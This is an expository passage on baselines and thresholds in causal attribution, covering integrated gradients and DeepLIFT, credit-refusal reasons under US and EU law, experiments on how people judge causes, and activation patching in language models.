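The choice of baseline is easiest to notice when the outcome did not occur. Suppose only the cow and the pig are in the weak boat, which floats with a load of 8. An empty boat also floats, so comparing the two doesn't explain why this one did. The attributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, a property called *completeness*. Here that difference is zero, and so is every animal's attribution.

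To explain why the boat floated, we need a baseline in which it sinks. Here the baseline is the full boat, which also carries the donkey, the sheep and the mouse. Together they would have added 7, so their absences get 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the credit for keeping the boat afloat.

The but-for test has a matching form. If an absent input of weight w had been present, the load would have been L + w, so the outcome would have occurred exactly when

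w ≥ θ − L.

The right-hand side is the shortfall, which is 1 here, so any one of the three missing animals would have sunk the boat by boarding it.

A baseline also shortens the list of absences that get credit for an outcome. An elephant would have sunk the boat too, but its absence gets no credit unless the baseline includes an elephant. If the weak boat sank under the cow and the donkey on Monday but carried them safely on Tuesday with the float attached, the float gets all the credit. A nerve cell is silent most of the time, and a complete list of the signals that might have made it fire would be useless. Someone who asks why the cell did not respond to one picture usually has in mind another picture to which it did respond. The answer is the inputs that differed between the two, including any inhibitory input that was active only for the picture that got no response.

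### Reasons for refusing a loan

A government has had to say which comparisons are acceptable in credit scoring. Under a simple scoring system, a lender gives an applicant points for things like income and payment history and adds them up. It refuses anyone whose total is below a cut-off, so a refusal is a case of a threshold unit not firing.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which gives a short residence in the area and a recent change of job as examples of useful reasons. Under the regulation, as quoted in a BankersOnline post, a statement that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score is "insufficient".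 So a lender can't give the total score as the reason, even though it decided the case.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), now responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on this duty. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people whose total was at or slightly above the cut-off, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either.

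The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. In this invented example, the cut-off is 60, tenure is time in the current job, and a high debt score means the applicant owes little.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 14 | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| History | 15 | 20 | 5 | 18 | 3 |
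| Tenure | 12 | 10 | −2 | 8 | −4 |
| Debt | 18 | 17 | −1 | 26 | 8 |
| Total | 55 | 61 | 6 | 70 | 15 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant's main weakness is payment history, followed by income. Compared with all applicants, the main weaknesses are income and debt, in equal measure. Both comparisons describe the same 55 points correctly, even though the applicant did slightly better on debt than those who just passed and much worse than applicants in general.

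These shortfalls are attributions with an average applicant as the baseline. Dividing each by the total shortfall gives the share of the refusal that integrated gradients would assign to it. History's share is 5/6 under the first comparison and 3/15 under the second. Tenure's share is negative in both, since it made a refusal less likely.

The first method always finds at least one factor on which a refused applicant is below the group's average, because people who just passed have an average total at or above the cut-off and the applicant's total is below it. Comparison with all applicants may find none. If the lender refuses most people, the four averages might be 9, 14, 11 and 16, for a total of 50. The applicant with 55 points is above all four averages, so the comparison gives no reason for the refusal. The average applicant would also have been refused, so, as with the empty boat, the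 baseline is on the same side of the threshold as the case we want to explain.

Some refusals can be explained without averages. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, the commentary requires it to give the bankruptcy as the reason. Such a factor blocks approval outright, just as an inhibitory input stops the McCulloch–Pitts unit from firing.

The notice can be very brief. The CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary doesn't require the lender to name the group it used for comparison, so the applicant in the example might receive a letter citing "credit history" from one bank and "income" and "debt" from another that scored the application identically.

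These rules remained in place through the changes of 2025 and 2026. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued in April, ended liability under the act for neutral policies with unequal effects, among other changes, but did not amend the section on notices or its commentary. A second rule, in May, removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders report about small-business loans, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Reporting that data is a separate duty from telling applicants why they were denied.

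In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular about credit decisions based on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The circular applied the duty to lenders who use artificial intelligence in any part of a credit decision, according to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The regulation the circular interpreted is still in force, and the commentary makes no exception for complicated models.

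Colorado will instead require banks, from January 2027, to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This list of inputs needs no baseline because it doesn't rank them. It helps an applicant whose income the bank recorded wrongly, but an applicant whose data are all correct still won't know which inputs mattered.

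### The same applicant with different data

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good.

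A court in Vienna asked what the firm had to tell her. The court's expert wanted the firm to disclose, among other things, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It also held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see.

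The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This compares her with herself in other circumstances rather than with other people. Such an explanation applies the but-for test and adds amounts. For example, the applicant with 55 points could be told that 15 points for income, or 20 for history, would have been enough.

An explanation of this kind is more useful than a US notice to someone who wants a different decision, because it includes how much would have to change. However, the firm still has to choose a comparison. Five more points from any factor would have been enough, as would three more from income and two more from debt. The ruling doesn't determine which of these a firm should describe, so a firm could choose one that is true but useless, such as a longer time in the same job for someone who has just been laid off.

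### Reference inputs and saturation

Researchers who study neural networks have to choose their own comparisons because no regulator sets them. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, a method in which the user supplies a baseline, called a *reference input*.

They designed it to deal with *saturation*, the flattening of the output that made the gradients so small for the fireboat picture. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two inputs, up to a maximum of 1. If both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, and the gradient is zero, so neither input seems to matter by either test. This is a graded form of overdetermination, like a boat so overloaded that it would sink even if any one passenger got off.

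In its basic form, DeepLIFT works as follows:

1. Run the network on the actual input and on the reference input, and record the value of every unit both times.
2. For each unit, divide the change in its output by the change in its summed input. This ratio replaces the gradient.
3. Multiply the ratios and the connection weights along each path from an input to the output, and add up the results for all the paths.
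4. Multiply the total by the change in that input.

In the example, with both reference inputs at 0, the summed input rises by 2 and the output by 1, a ratio of 1/2. Each input rose by 1, so each gets 1/2. For the weak boat, with an empty boat as the reference, the output changes by 1 and the load by 15, so the cow gets 5/15. For a single unit, these shares match those from integrated gradients, but DeepLIFT works directly on an all-or-nothing step because it never uses the slope.

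Comparing with a reference also prevents attributions from jumping suddenly at a threshold. A ReLU unit with a bias of −10 outputs zero at an input of 9.9, and multiplying the input by the gradient also gives zero. At 10.1 the output is only 0.1, but the same calculation attributes 10.1 to the input and −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT, with a reference of 0, attributes 0.1 to the input and nothing to the bias, since the bias is the same for the actual input and the reference. With a reference of 12, where the output is 2, DeepLIFT can also explain why the unit outputs zero at an input of 6, by attributing −2 to the input.

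Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they used a blank image, since that is the background people write on. For DNA, where a sequence with no letters would make little sense, they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or the average over many shuffled copies of the same sequence. Shuffling changes only the order of the letters, so the scores then reflect how the letters are arranged.

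Methods that use the same reference can still divide the credit differently. If a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, and these are 5 and 3 with references of 0, the basic version of DeepLIFT gives all 3 units of output to the smaller input, even though the output would also have been 0 if the larger input had been 0. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule to handle such cases and to approximate Shapley's shares more closely. It treats positive and negative contributions separately.

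### Attributions as forecasts

An applicant who learns that debt cost 8 points will probably conclude that paying some of it off would help. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that inferences like this can be no better than random guessing. The theorem covers every complete and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A *linear* method satisfies Shapley's additivity condition, applied here to models that are sums of simpler ones.

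Suppose two lenders both give 26 points to an applicant with no debt and 18 points to one who owes £10,000. The first lender's model subtracts 0.8 points for every £1,000 owed. Under the second lender's model, the score falls faster, to 16 points at £8,000, and then climbs back to 18 at £10,000. Nobody would design the second curve, but a flexible model can learn one like it from data.

| Debt | First model | Second model |
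|---|---|---|
| £0 | 26 | 26 |
| £8,000 | 19.6 | 16 |
| £9,000 | 18.8 | 17 |
| £10,000 | 18 | 18 |

For an applicant who owes £10,000, with no debt as the baseline, debt has an attribution of −8 in both models. By linearity, we can treat the points for debt separately from the rest of the score. Then, by completeness, the attribution equals the points at £10,000 minus the points at £0, regardless of the points for debts in between. But repaying £1,000 raises the score by 0.8 in the first model and lowers it by 1 in the second.

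The attribution is the same for both models, so anyone who sees only that number has to make the same forecast for both. If they predict with probability p that repaying £1,000 will help, they are right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. Averaged over the two, they are right half the time whatever p is, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The result holds under two main conditions. The models must be flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the actual input, which neural networks easily are. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes we are asking about. If the applicant in the example is considering repaying the whole debt, the attribution is a correct forecast for both models, since both would add 8 points.

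The example also shows that attributions can depend heavily on the baseline. In the second model, raising the baseline from £0 to £8,000 changes the attribution of debt from −8 to +2, so the same debt now helps the applicant instead of hurting them. Averaging over several baselines, which Shrikumar and colleagues sometimes recommend, would give −3 for these two. The average hides the disagreement between their results and still wouldn't predict the effect of repaying £1,000.

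The theorem shows that an attribution alone does not guarantee a good forecast, though it does not show that attributions usually mislead. The guarantee has to come from knowledge about the model. If we know that a lender takes off a fixed number of points per £1,000 of debt, the attribution forecasts perfectly. If we know only that more debt never earns more points, we can rule out the second model, but not one that awards points in bands, like the intervals that the Vienna court's expert asked about. If every debt from £9,000 to £12,000 earns 18 points, repaying £1,000 within that band does not change the points.

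Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what we want to know and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can work better than more elaborate methods. For the applicant, that means running the model again with a debt of £9,000. This is close to the explanation the Court of Justice suggested, but it predicts only what the model would do with the new data. In practice, someone who repays a debt may have less cash afterwards, which may also affect the score.

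### Is the baseline a defect?

The cow's share can go from a third to nothing without any change to the boat because the question has changed, so the difference doesn't show that the share was never a fact. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel describes a priest asking the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks. Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed instead of living honestly, and Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places, but neither was mistaken about what caused the robberies.

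Philosophers call such questions *contrastive*, because they ask why one thing happened rather than another. The observers on Venus who blamed the forest fire on oxygen were also drawing a contrast, between the forest and a place without oxygen. On this view a share, like a height, has to be measured from something. A hill can be 300 metres above the sea and 50 metres above the village, and both heights are matters of fact. The cow's share is just as definite once we name the boat we are comparing with.

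The comparison with height is weak because mapmakers agreed long ago to measure from sea level, whereas people have reasons to disagree about where to measure from when money depends on the shares. If the harbourmaster divides the cost of raising the boat in proportion to what each animal added, the cow's owner will argue that the cow was always aboard and should count as part of the boat. The mouse's owner may claim the same for the mouse. Facts about weights or thresholds can't settle this, but a contract or a custom might, as the insurance policies did in the Covid-19 case.

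An answer that depends on a baseline does harm when people conceal the baseline or use the answer for a different question. Lenders can lawfully conceal the baseline, because they may choose whichever of the two comparisons gives the less awkward reasons and need not tell the applicant which one they chose. An applicant who reads "credit history" may then spend a year repairing it, even though the lender's other method would have given income as the reason. Lenders could name the comparison group by adding one line to the letter.

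## How people judge threshold cases

Psychologists can measure how people habitually explain outcomes such as a refusal letter or a sunken boat. In a typical experiment, participants know every input and the rule that combines them, and then rate how far each input caused the outcome. Their ratings show which answers people find natural, but in several of the experiments those answers are not true of the mechanism.

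### Naming two causes at once

Nearly all earlier experiments on this topic asked participants about one cause at a time. *Plural causes*, by Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, also tested judgements about groups of causes. In the experiment's game, a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins with at least two coloured balls, so each urn is an input of weight 1 and θ is 2. The chance of drawing a coloured ball is 0.05 for the low urn, 0.5 for the middle urn and 0.95 for the high urn. Participants played ten practice rounds, then watched a player called John draw a coloured ball from each urn. John had one more coloured ball than he needed, so no single draw passes the but-for test.

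The researchers recruited 400 people and analysed the ratings of the 356 who passed a comprehension check. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated to what extent John won because of each draw, each pair of draws, and all three. They rated the middle urn as the strongest single cause, and their ratings of the low and high urns did not differ significantly. Among the pairs, they rated the middle and high urns as the strongest cause, well above the low and middle urns.

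These ratings rule out the idea that people judge a pair by judging each draw separately and then adding or averaging the results. Since the low and high urns had similar ratings, pairing either with the middle urn should have given a similar combined rating.

Participants treated a group as a single candidate cause, as the sufficient-set view does. But that view does not explain which pair they preferred. Any two coloured balls are just enough to win, so all three pairs are minimal sufficient sets, and they differ only in how likely they are. A share based on weights would not distinguish between the draws either.

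### Correlation across imagined games

Tadeg Quillien's *counterfactual effect-size model*, first published in 2020, explains how those chances could affect the ratings. It has three steps:

1. Imagine many other ways the game could have gone. In each one, every draw stays as it was with probability s. Otherwise, draw again from that urn.
2. Apply the rule to find out whether the player wins.
3. Score each possible cause by the correlation, across the imagined games, between its happening and the player's winning. A pair counts as happening only if both of its draws produce a coloured ball.

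If s is 0, every draw is fresh and the player wins half the games. The middle urn gives a coloured ball and the player wins in 47.625% of games, compared with 25% if the two were unrelated. To get the correlation, we divide the difference by the product of the two standard deviations, which are both 0.5. The result is 0.22625 / 0.25, or about 0.91. The table also includes scores for s = 0.89, the value that best fitted the participants' ratings.

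| Cause | Score with s = 0 | Score with s = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| middle | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| high | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| low and middle | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| low and high | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| middle and high | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| all three | 0.16 | 0.19 |

We can see why one pair does so well from a formula for any group that guarantees a win. If the whole group turns up with probability p, and the player wins with probability W, the group's score is

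√( [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − W) / W] ).

W is the same for every group, so the most likely group has the highest score. The middle and high urns both give coloured balls in 19 out of 40 games, while the low and middle urns both do so in only 1 out of 40.

The model did not fit the ratings perfectly. Participants rated "low and middle" slightly above "low and high", while the model predicts the opposite order. They also rated pairs higher than the model predicts, perhaps because naming two draws gives a fuller account of what happened.

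If a coin toss decides whether each animal boards, the model ranks single passengers in the same order as the Banzhaf count. In the weak boat, the cow scores 0.57 and the mouse 0.06, while the cow and the donkey together score 0.70. In the tight boat, each animal scores 0.18, and all five together score 1. People who judged boats as they judged urns would therefore prefer to name a group. "The load reached 9" would also score 1 in the weak boat, because it is true exactly when the boat sinks. Konuk and colleagues did not offer participants that kind of answer, so their results don't show whether people would have preferred to cite the total load.

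The model also fits awkwardly with Lewontin's argument about interacting causes, because when inputs are independent, the square of an input's score is its share of the variation in the outcome, the measure Lewontin criticised. The middle urn accounts for 82% of the variation in winning when s is 0. But in the game John played, each urn contributed one ball to a total of three. The participants' preference for the middle urn reflects how the game usually goes and adds no information about how that total reached two.

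### Which states elected Biden

A US presidential election is a threshold unit in which each state's weight is its number of electoral votes and θ is 270. Joe Biden won 306 in 2020, 36 more than he needed. California, with 55, was the only state that passed the but-for test, because no other state he won had more than 36.

In *Causal Judgment in the Wild*, Quillien and Barlev (2022) asked 207 Americans how much they agreed, for each state Biden won, that he won the presidency because he won that state. Participants rated Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin above California, although Wisconsin had less than a fifth as many electoral votes as California.

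The effect-size model requires a large set of other ways the election could have gone, so the researchers used 40,000 simulated elections from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight and 80,000 from The Economist. With either set, the model's scores correlated at 0.77 with the average ratings. The correlation was about 0.6 for a rival model that combines how necessary and how sufficient each state was, based on the states where the researchers could calculate its scores. It was only 0.36 for Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which ignores probabilities.

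In the simulations, Biden nearly always won California, whether he won or lost the presidency, so the state's result had little correlation with the outcome. FiveThirtyEight gave him a 58% chance of winning Georgia, which had 16 electoral votes, so in many simulations the presidency depended on it. People seem to treat California's result as part of the background because it rarely changed.

Participants may have been repeating the news. They answered at the end of November, after weeks of coverage of the close states, and the researchers had excluded anyone who had not followed the election. Quillien and Barlev reply that participants could have known which states were close and still based their ratings on electoral votes. That is a fair reply, but journalists may already have described those states as the ones that decided the election. Party loyalty had little effect on the ranking. The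 average ratings of Biden voters and Trump voters correlated at 0.97, although only 29 participants had voted for Trump.

These ratings are evidence that neither shares by weight nor the but-for test accurately describes what people say. They don't show that California contributed less, since Biden would have had 251 electoral votes and lost without it. But a campaign manager looking for places where more effort might have changed the result would do better with the participants' list than with a list of the largest states.

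### Two ways to win

In a second experiment, Konuk and colleagues added an urn and changed the rule. Two urns held purple balls and two held yellow ones, along with white balls, and a player won by drawing two purple or two yellow balls.

No single threshold unit can follow this rule. The weights of the two purple urns would have to add up to at least θ, and so would those of the two yellow urns, so all four would total at least 2θ. But the same four urns also form two mixed pairs, each with one purple and one yellow urn. Neither mixed pair wins, so the weights in each must add up to less than θ, and all four must total less than 2θ, which is a contradiction. The rule therefore needs one unit for each colour and a third that responds to either.

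The researchers analysed 36 ratings from each of 311 participants. When a player had drawn coloured balls from all four urns, participants rated same-coloured pairs 7.02 out of 9 on average and mixed pairs 4.90. In another round, the player drew two purple balls and one yellow. The purple pair received the highest possible rating from 260 of the 311 participants, and more than half gave the yellow ball the lowest. Adding the yellow ball to any explanation lowered its rating.

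Both results favour the sufficient-set view. The same-colour pairs are the minimal sufficient sets for a win, and participants penalised explanations that included an unnecessary member. The effect-size model predicted a weaker preference for same-colour pairs. Its best-fitting value of s also fell from 0.89 in the first experiment to 0.21 in this one, which is a large change for two similar games if s measures how people imagine alternatives.

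The ratings for losses were much stranger. A player loses by drawing at least one white ball from the purple urns and at least one from the yellow urns, so the minimal sufficient sets for a loss are the mixed pairs. Anyone who knows the winning pairs can derive these mixed pairs, just as we derived the weak boat's blocking sets from its sufficient sets. But when a player had drawn four white balls, participants rated mixed pairs no higher than same-colour pairs (6.19 versus 6.37). They rated groups of three higher, at 7.37, although every group of three includes a white ball the loss did not require.

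Konuk and colleagues suggest that people judge the causes of a loss as if losing required a white ball from every urn. They compare this with the sentence "The boys didn't do their homework", which most listeners take to mean that none of them did. Adding this assumption raised the model's correlation with the ratings for four white balls from −0.38 to 0.82. The researchers proposed the assumption to explain results that had surprised them, so it needs an independent test. There is less doubt that when participants explained why a threshold was not reached, their ratings did not follow the rule, even though they had learned it correctly.

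### Earlier and later events

In five experiments with 5,507 participants, people were more inclined to name a later event than an earlier one as the cause, consistent with the proverb of the last feather. For example, they favored the last basket of a basketball game over the first. The preference reversed when either event alone would have been enough to produce the outcome.

In *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, Quillien, O'Neill and Henne use an explanation of both patterns that Henne and others gave in 2021. People find it easier to imagine a recent event going differently, so a recent event has a lower s in the effect-size model. This produces the reversal in a unit with two inputs of weight 1. Suppose that, in the cases people imagine, the earlier input is present 90% of the time and the later one 50%.

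| Threshold | Score of earlier input | Score of later input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (both needed) | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 (either enough) | 0.69 | 0.23 |

Quillien and colleagues tested the explanation on existing ratings of a story about a package on a conveyor belt. One person puts the package on the belt, another turns on a scanner that would block it, and a third unplugs the scanner. Different participants had read about these events in different orders. The researchers used the data to estimate s, which measures how firmly people kept each event fixed in imagination. It was 0.92 for the first event, 0.71 for the second and 0.17 for the third. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for a version in which people simply favour whatever happened last.

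A supporter of the last-input view could argue that even the reversal fits it. If one input is enough, the first to arrive takes the load over the threshold, so the earlier event is the pivot. However, in the five experiments, asking people to imagine the earlier event going differently weakened the pattern. That request changes which event people think about but not the events themselves, so at least part of the preference comes from attention. Order can also mislead people about a total. *A common cognitive bias is fueling distrust in election outcomes* (Petrova, 2025) reports evidence that a legitimate late comeback in a vote count can look suspicious because of the order in which officials report the votes.

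### Scoring after the result is settled

Suppose two players each toss a coin and win a prize only if the coins match. The first gets heads and the second gets tails. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and colleagues, in *Rational Order Effects in Responsibility Attributions*, cite a finding that 92% of people expected the blame to fall on the second player, although the mismatch depended equally on both tosses. In 1997 the psychologist Barbara Spellman proposed that people judge how much an event contributed to an outcome by how much it changed the outcome's probability. In this game, the first toss leaves the chance of winning at one half, and the second reduces it to zero.

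On Spellman's account, a contribution made after the result is certain should get no credit. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, tested this with an invented sport that works much like the tight boat. Three athletes perform in turn, each scoring from 0 to 10, and their team qualifies for the Olympics with a total of 15 or more. Each athlete knows the earlier scores. The 41 participants watched 32 teams and then rated each athlete's credit or blame from 0 to 10.

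Teams whose members all had the same score give the clearest comparison. When all three scored 6 or all three scored 7, the third athlete was the pivot, taking the total from 12 to 18 or from 14 to 21. Participants still gave her about 0.7 points less credit than her teammates. When all three scored 8 or 9, the second athlete had already taken the team past 15, and the third got about 2.8 points less. So participants discounted a score that came after the threshold was crossed, but gave no extra credit for the score that crossed it. This is evidence against the last-input view as an account of how people give credit.

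The discount also depended on what the athlete knew. Another 78 participants saw the same scores in the same order, but the researchers told them that the athletes did not know one another's results. In teams with identical scores, the third athlete got about as much credit and blame as the others. Her points were just as unnecessary as before, but she did not know that, so it could not have been her reason for holding back.

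Participants in both experiments gave more credit and less blame for a high score than for a low one, even after the result was settled. Spellman's account does not predict this. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that a high score matters because it would have made a difference if the teammates had done somewhat worse. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that participants started from each athlete's score and adjusted it. Either way, the ratings look more like shares of responsibility than the result of a search for one decisive input.

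### Importance before anyone acts

People also seem to consider how important someone was before the event. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) call this *criticality*. They distinguish it from *pivotality*, which is how close the person came to making the difference, given what actually happened, and which they measure with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. In their simplest measure of criticality, a player whose success is essential scores 1, and one of n interchangeable players scores 1/n.

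They also give a version that uses probabilities:

criticality = 1 − P(team wins, given that the player fails) / P(team wins, given that the player succeeds).

We can apply this measure of criticality to sinking a boat by treating being aboard as the equivalent of success. If a coin toss decides whether each of the other animals boards, the weak boat's chance of sinking is 11/16 with the cow aboard and 2/16 without it, so the cow's criticality is 9/11. The mouse's criticality is 1/7. In the tight boat, every animal has a criticality of 1.

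Forty participants judged teams whose members each passed or failed a task of clicking on a moving dot. One comparison involved two teams in which all four members failed. The first team needed only one success, so any member could have saved it. The second needed four, so no member could have saved it alone. Participants nevertheless held members of the second team more responsible. Criticality explains this, because every member of the second team was essential and no member of the first was.

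Pivotality still mattered. In a set of teams where the player's criticality was always 1, the average responsibility rating rose from 48 to 90 out of 100 as the player came closer to making the difference. When pivotality stayed at 1/2 and criticality rose from 1/3 to 1, the average rating rose from 25 to 66. A weighted combination of the two measures correlated at 0.90 with the ratings, compared with 0.77 for pivotality alone and 0.67 for criticality alone.

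Lagnado and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that tested whether people divide a fixed amount of blame. A team needed successes from both C and D, and from at least one of A and B. This is a threshold unit with weights of 2 for C and D, weights of 1 for A and B, and θ = 5. When the team lost, participants blamed A more if C had succeeded than if B had. The same number of players failed in both cases, so equal division would have given A the same blame. The team still needed A or B when C succeeded, but it no longer needed A when B succeeded.

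People can also respond to amounts that have no effect on the outcome. In a game where each team member estimated the number of triangles in a figure, one version required every estimate to be within 2 of the correct number. Participants put more blame on a player who was off by 4 than on one who was off by 3, although both had exceeded the limit.

### Effort and force

When several people try to lift a box, it rises if their combined force at least equals its weight. Suppose a strong person uses a force of 5 but could use 10, while a weaker person also uses 5, which is the most they can manage. Both add the same amount to the combined force, so every measure based on the sum assigns them equal shares.

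Most people would probably not treat them alike. Across four experiments with 717 participants, a combination of how hard each person tried and whether a different effort could have changed the outcome best described people's ratings. *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, by Xiang, Landy and colleagues, used similar materials to study how people give bonuses, with 360 participants in the first two experiments. Willingness to try mattered there too.

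In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of task to three language models from the GPT-4 generation. The models mostly assigned responsibility according to the force each person actually exerted. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues extended the comparison to ten models and found that the models differed from people mainly when the lift failed.

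The quantity being summed is force, so on this task the language models' answers were closer to proportional shares than people's were. That doesn't make people's answers mistaken, because someone choosing a partner for the next lift has good reason to care that the stronger person was holding back, even though both contributed equally to this one.

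## What happens inside trained networks

We can only imagine the boat with different passengers, but researchers can rerun a neural network with any of its internal values changed. This should make causes easier to identify, but the usual experiments can still miss every input that made a unit fire because of how inputs add up to cross a threshold.

The usual experiment is patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find which parts of the model recall this fact, a researcher can save the internal values from a run on "The Louvre is in", copy them one at a time into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and measure how far each one moves the output from "Rome" towards "Paris".

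The prompt about the Louvre is the baseline, like the reference input in DeepLIFT. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the test can only detect components whose response depends on the landmark. Patching in values from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate the components that represent the language of the prompt.

### Switching inputs off and on

Patching works in two directions between a clean run, here the prompt about the Colosseum, and a corrupted run, the prompt about the Louvre. *Noising* tests whether a clean value is necessary by replacing it with the corrupted value in the clean run and checking whether the clean answer remains. *Denoising* tests whether a clean value is sufficient by putting it into the corrupted run and checking whether the clean answer returns.

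Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noising and denoising can give different results. If a component needs both of its inputs (an AND gate), noising detects both and denoising detects neither. The results are reversed if either input is enough (an OR gate).

Most thresholds lie between these extremes. Suppose the clean prompt switches on m inputs of weight 1, the corrupted prompt switches on none, and the unit fires at a load of k or more, where k is at most m. Noising one input leaves a load of m − 1. The output changes only if

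m − 1 < k, which means m = k.

Denoising one input in an otherwise silent unit gives a load of 1. The output changes only if

1 ≥ k, which means k = 1.

With five inputs on, the results are:

| Threshold | Inputs that noising detects | Inputs that denoising detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (OR) | 0 | 5 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (AND) | 5 | 0 |

At a threshold of 3, both tests give zero for every input, although the unit fired only because of those inputs. With 100 inputs on, the same thing happens at 98 of the 100 possible thresholds.

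When the weights differ, noising applies the but-for test and detects any input that weighs more than the surplus, while denoising detects any input that weighs at least θ. In the tight boat, noising detects all five animals and denoising detects none. In the weak boat, neither detects any.

Patching several inputs together solves the problem. With m inputs and a threshold of k, noising a group changes the output if the group contains at least m − k + 1 inputs, and denoising it changes the output if it contains at least k. With five inputs and a threshold of 3, noising or denoising any group of three changes the output. The smallest groups that change the output when noised are the minimal blocking sets, and the smallest that change it when denoised are the minimal sufficient sets, so patching every group in both ways would find all the sets of both kinds.

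The drawback of testing groups is how many there are. Five inputs form only ten groups of three. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use for such tests, has 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. These heads form 487,344 groups of three and about 481 million groups of five.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections in a circuit into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own amount to the result. The paper's smallest examples use ReLU. If x is the sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x − 1) is an AND gate and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR gate.

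Chen and colleagues prove that noising recovers all the connections in AND and ADDER gates, while denoising recovers all those in OR and ADDER gates. Most methods of finding circuits use only noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates. Chen and colleagues run both searches and label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same gates and also combines the two searches.

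Chen and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 small with three existing search methods and three tasks. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Deleting a circuit found by the combined search hurt the model's performance more than deleting a circuit of the same size found by noising, so noising had missed connections that mattered.

The combined search was also more repeatable. The researchers ran each search on the Mary and John task with 30 random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs of circuits. For circuits of 1,000 connections found with a method called EdgePruning, pairs from the noising search differed by about 90 more connections than pairs from the combined search. For the other two methods, the gaps were about 22 and 5 connections.

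The gates were also partly interpretable as parts of a mechanism. AND gates usually received connections from heads with different functions, whereas the inputs to an OR gate nearly always had the same function and seemed interchangeable. But the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the noising circuits did, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is largely theoretical. Their labels also depend on making the two circuits the same size, because if one search is more lenient, some ADDER connections are mislabelled.

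A unit with five inputs and a threshold of 3 causes a further problem because it is none of the three gates. One of the search methods goes through the connections in order and discards each one whose replacement changes nothing. Under noising, it discards the first two inputs and keeps the other three, which are just enough to reach the threshold. Under denoising, it switches on the first two without effect and discards them, then keeps the other three because switching on any of them makes the unit fire. The method would therefore label the last three inputs an ADDER gate and omit the first two, which contributed exactly as much.

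The network has no parts that correspond to the ten groups of three inputs, though we could describe the unit as an OR of ten ANDs, one for each group. The answer depends on the order of the search, which is a better clue. In reverse order, both searches would keep the first three inputs and discard the last two.

### When other components compensate

Components of a language model can behave differently when another component is missing, which makes redundancy harder to detect than in the weak boat, where a spare passenger weighs the same whether or not the cow is aboard.

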